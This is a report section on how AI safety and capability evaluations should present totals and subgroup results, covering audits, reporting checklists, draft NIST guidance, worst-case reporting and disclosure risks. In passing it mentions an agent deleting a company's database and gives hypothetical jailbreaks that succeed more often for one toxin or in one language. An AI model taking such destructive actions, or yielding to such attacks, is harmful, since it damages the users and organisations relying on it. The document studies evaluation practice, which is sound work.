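*EVALUATION CARDS* replaces bare scores with a five-level path. The levels are the family of related benchmarks, the composite (a named index that combines several benchmarks), the benchmark, the split (such as the Python questions in a coding test) and the metric, or scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues designed the path so that readers can trace a broad claim about a family down to the result that supports it. They built it into a working website, which covered 5,816 models by June 2026.

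This standard is the most useful one for relating a total to its subgroups, because it gives the split its own place. But a reader can't recompute a total from the path alone. For a safety score that combines eleven hazards, the reader also needs each hazard's result and weight.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting dangerous capability evaluations, developed after consulting 23 experts. Under the checklist, developers should report the number of test items, the average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and a human baseline or other comparison. They should also state what results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Finally, they should state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions before the test. The checklist currently covers only benchmarks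 about chemical and biological weapons. None of its summary criteria requires results by subgroup, so a developer could satisfy all of them with one average over very different tasks.

Official guidance is mostly voluntary and partly in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 with a section on analysing and reporting results. Princeton University quotes the draft as advising evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results, the scores for individual prompts, are more useful than any fixed set of subgroups because readers can group them as they like.

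A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), is weaker on this point. In its template for describing AI models, evaluation results are a recommended field, but the field that mentions "aggregate and disaggregated performance metrics" and the field for confidence intervals are both optional. A developer could follow the template and publish a total without subgroup results or confidence intervals. The template also covers only the model, not the filters and other safeguards around it in a product, so a safety rate for the product may not belong in it.

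The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check whether what they want to measure has parts, and to measure the parts separately or at least keep them from distorting the result. It also advises using the same scoring rules and judges for every system. Its guidance mainly concerns tests of ability, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to present subgroup results beside the total.

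### What the Evaluation Cards audit measured

Reuel and colleagues used their website to audit 101,955 published results from 30 organisations. They looked at 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Combinations that lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% |
| Median share of documentation fields completed for a benchmark | 10.7% |
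| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

The missing settings are usually the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. These settings may affect scores a great deal. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another 61.8%.

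These figures don't measure whether the results are correct or the tests are good. They also don't show how often evaluators publish subgroup results with a total, or explain how they weighted the total. An evaluator could record every setting and still publish only a misleading average. Reuel and colleagues note that the threshold for disagreement ignores sampling error, so some of the 94 disagreements may be due to chance. The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and leading models.

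The median completeness of 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields, is an example of a total that hides two groups. Much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because two thirds of the benchmarks have no generated description. Some of these may be thoroughly documented in a paper that the system has not processed.

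The rate of disagreement depends on which results are included. It is 51.9% among groups of results where several organisations used the same metric, and 7.2% among all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party. Anyone who quotes either figure should say which results it covers.

### Which result to put first

A report should give the total first when a decision applies to every subgroup and good results in one can make up for bad results in another. For example, a city deciding whether to allow a robotaxi service wants to know how many total injuries to expect. The mix of subgroups in the total should then match the expected use, and the report should show how the total changes if that expectation is wrong.

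Evaluators should report the worst subgroup's result first when an attacker can choose the subgroup. If an assistant refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons in English and 60% in another language, an attacker will use the other language, however few ordinary users write in it. The worst result also matters most when everyone is entitled to a minimum standard. For example, a health service can't make up for giving Telugu speakers bad advice by giving English speakers better advice.

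In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups asked NIST to recommend separate results for each legally protected group when AI is used in housing, lending, health care and similar fields. They also want evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect differences between these groups. This matters because separate results are of little use if the prompts never give the system an opportunity to discriminate.

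The worst subgroup's measured rate tends to overstate its true rate. Suppose a system has a true unsafe-response rate of 10% in each of twelve subgroups, and testers use 50 prompts for each. Chance alone will give the worst subgroup a rate of about 17% on average. Splitting the results more finely raises the worst rate further, so a developer who tests more subgroups will seem to have a more dangerous system. Testers should state how many subgroups they compared and retest the worst one with new prompts before treating its rate as an estimate. Partial pooling also reduces the exaggeration, but may hide a real problem in a small subgroup.

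The worst behaviour may occur outside the worst subgroup, even in one with an excellent average. Princeton University recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of their severity, because an agent that rarely fails may still delete a company's database when it does.

Publishing no total is best when different reasonable weights rank different systems first, as they did for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, or when the subgroups have no common measure. The evaluator can instead report the weight at which the order changes.

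### Readers who want one number

Many readers don't have time to study a table. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and all the policy specialists among them said that policymakers need clear takeaways. If an evaluator refuses to give a total, someone else will probably average the rows, most likely with equal weights, and publish the result without explanation.

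A summary can be short without being a bare total. "8% unsafe answers on an even mix of easy and hard prompts" is still one number, and it is much harder to misuse than "8% unsafe answers". For a yes-or-no decision, a buyer could require an upper limit below 1% for every hazard instead of using a single score. This rule is easy to apply and prevents a good result for defamation from offsetting a bad one for weapons.

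A developer can publish a bad result in row 37 of a long table, where readers may miss it, and claim to have disclosed it. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long documents can overwhelm readers. They suggest separate versions for different audiences, or a format that lets readers open more detail when they want it. Reuel and colleagues built a research view and a plain-language summary, which has a fixed place for the main caveat.

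The developer usually writes the summary, so there should also be a rule about what it includes. A simple rule is that the sentence after the total must name the worst planned subgroup and give its rate and size. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the summary could read "The equal-weight average is 7.0%, but the rate for gore is 29.2%," with the size of the gore subgroup added.

### Developers who choose the splits

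A developer can hide a bad subgroup result by merging that subgroup with a good one. In an earlier example, an assistant gave unsafe answers to 12% of 100 self-harm prompts and 2% of 900 fraud prompts. If the developer reports the two together as "sensitive topics", the rate is 3%. A developer could also hide a bad result by splitting the category into parts so small that none differs significantly from the average.

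*Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends both registering a study's plans in advance and reporting results by subgroup. The two work best together, because a registered list of subgroups prevents the developer from choosing them after seeing the results. The developer could still register convenient categories, but using categories defined by an outside body, as the fair-housing groups want for protected classes, limits that choice too.

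Another solution is to let readers make their own splits. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that subgroup evaluation should be interactive, so that users can define and compare the subgroups that matter to them. A hospital could then look at medical questions in the languages its patients speak, a subgroup the developer is unlikely to have reported. But readers who explore hundreds of combinations will find some alarming results by chance, just as the ISIS-2 trial found that aspirin seemed useless for patients with certain star signs. An interactive tool should show the size of every subgroup and the interval around its result, and ideally hold back some prompts for checking what users find.

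If interactive tools or item-level results reveal the prompts, developers can train their next models on them, and the benchmark will then overstate safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. Testers can still publish each prompt's score, category, language and difficulty without the prompt itself. Readers can then recompute the total with any mix of those features.

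### Results that are dangerous to publish

A subgroup table can help attackers. If it shows that one jailbreak works on 40% of requests about a particular toxin but rarely on other requests, attackers will know where to start. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

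Leaving a category out of the table may not be enough to hide its result. Suppose a developer reports that 3% of all 1,000 answers were unsafe, and that 2% of the 900 answers in the published categories were unsafe. Readers can calculate that 30 answers were unsafe in total and 18 in the published categories, so 12 of the 100 answers in the missing category were unsafe. The developer should also exclude the missing category from the published total, and state that the total excludes it.

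Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results that would be harmless to publish. In its statement, the independent body should at least say how many categories are missing, whether it agrees that publishing them would be dangerous, and whether their results are worse than the published total. A reader could then see that the total leaves out something serious without learning how to exploit it.
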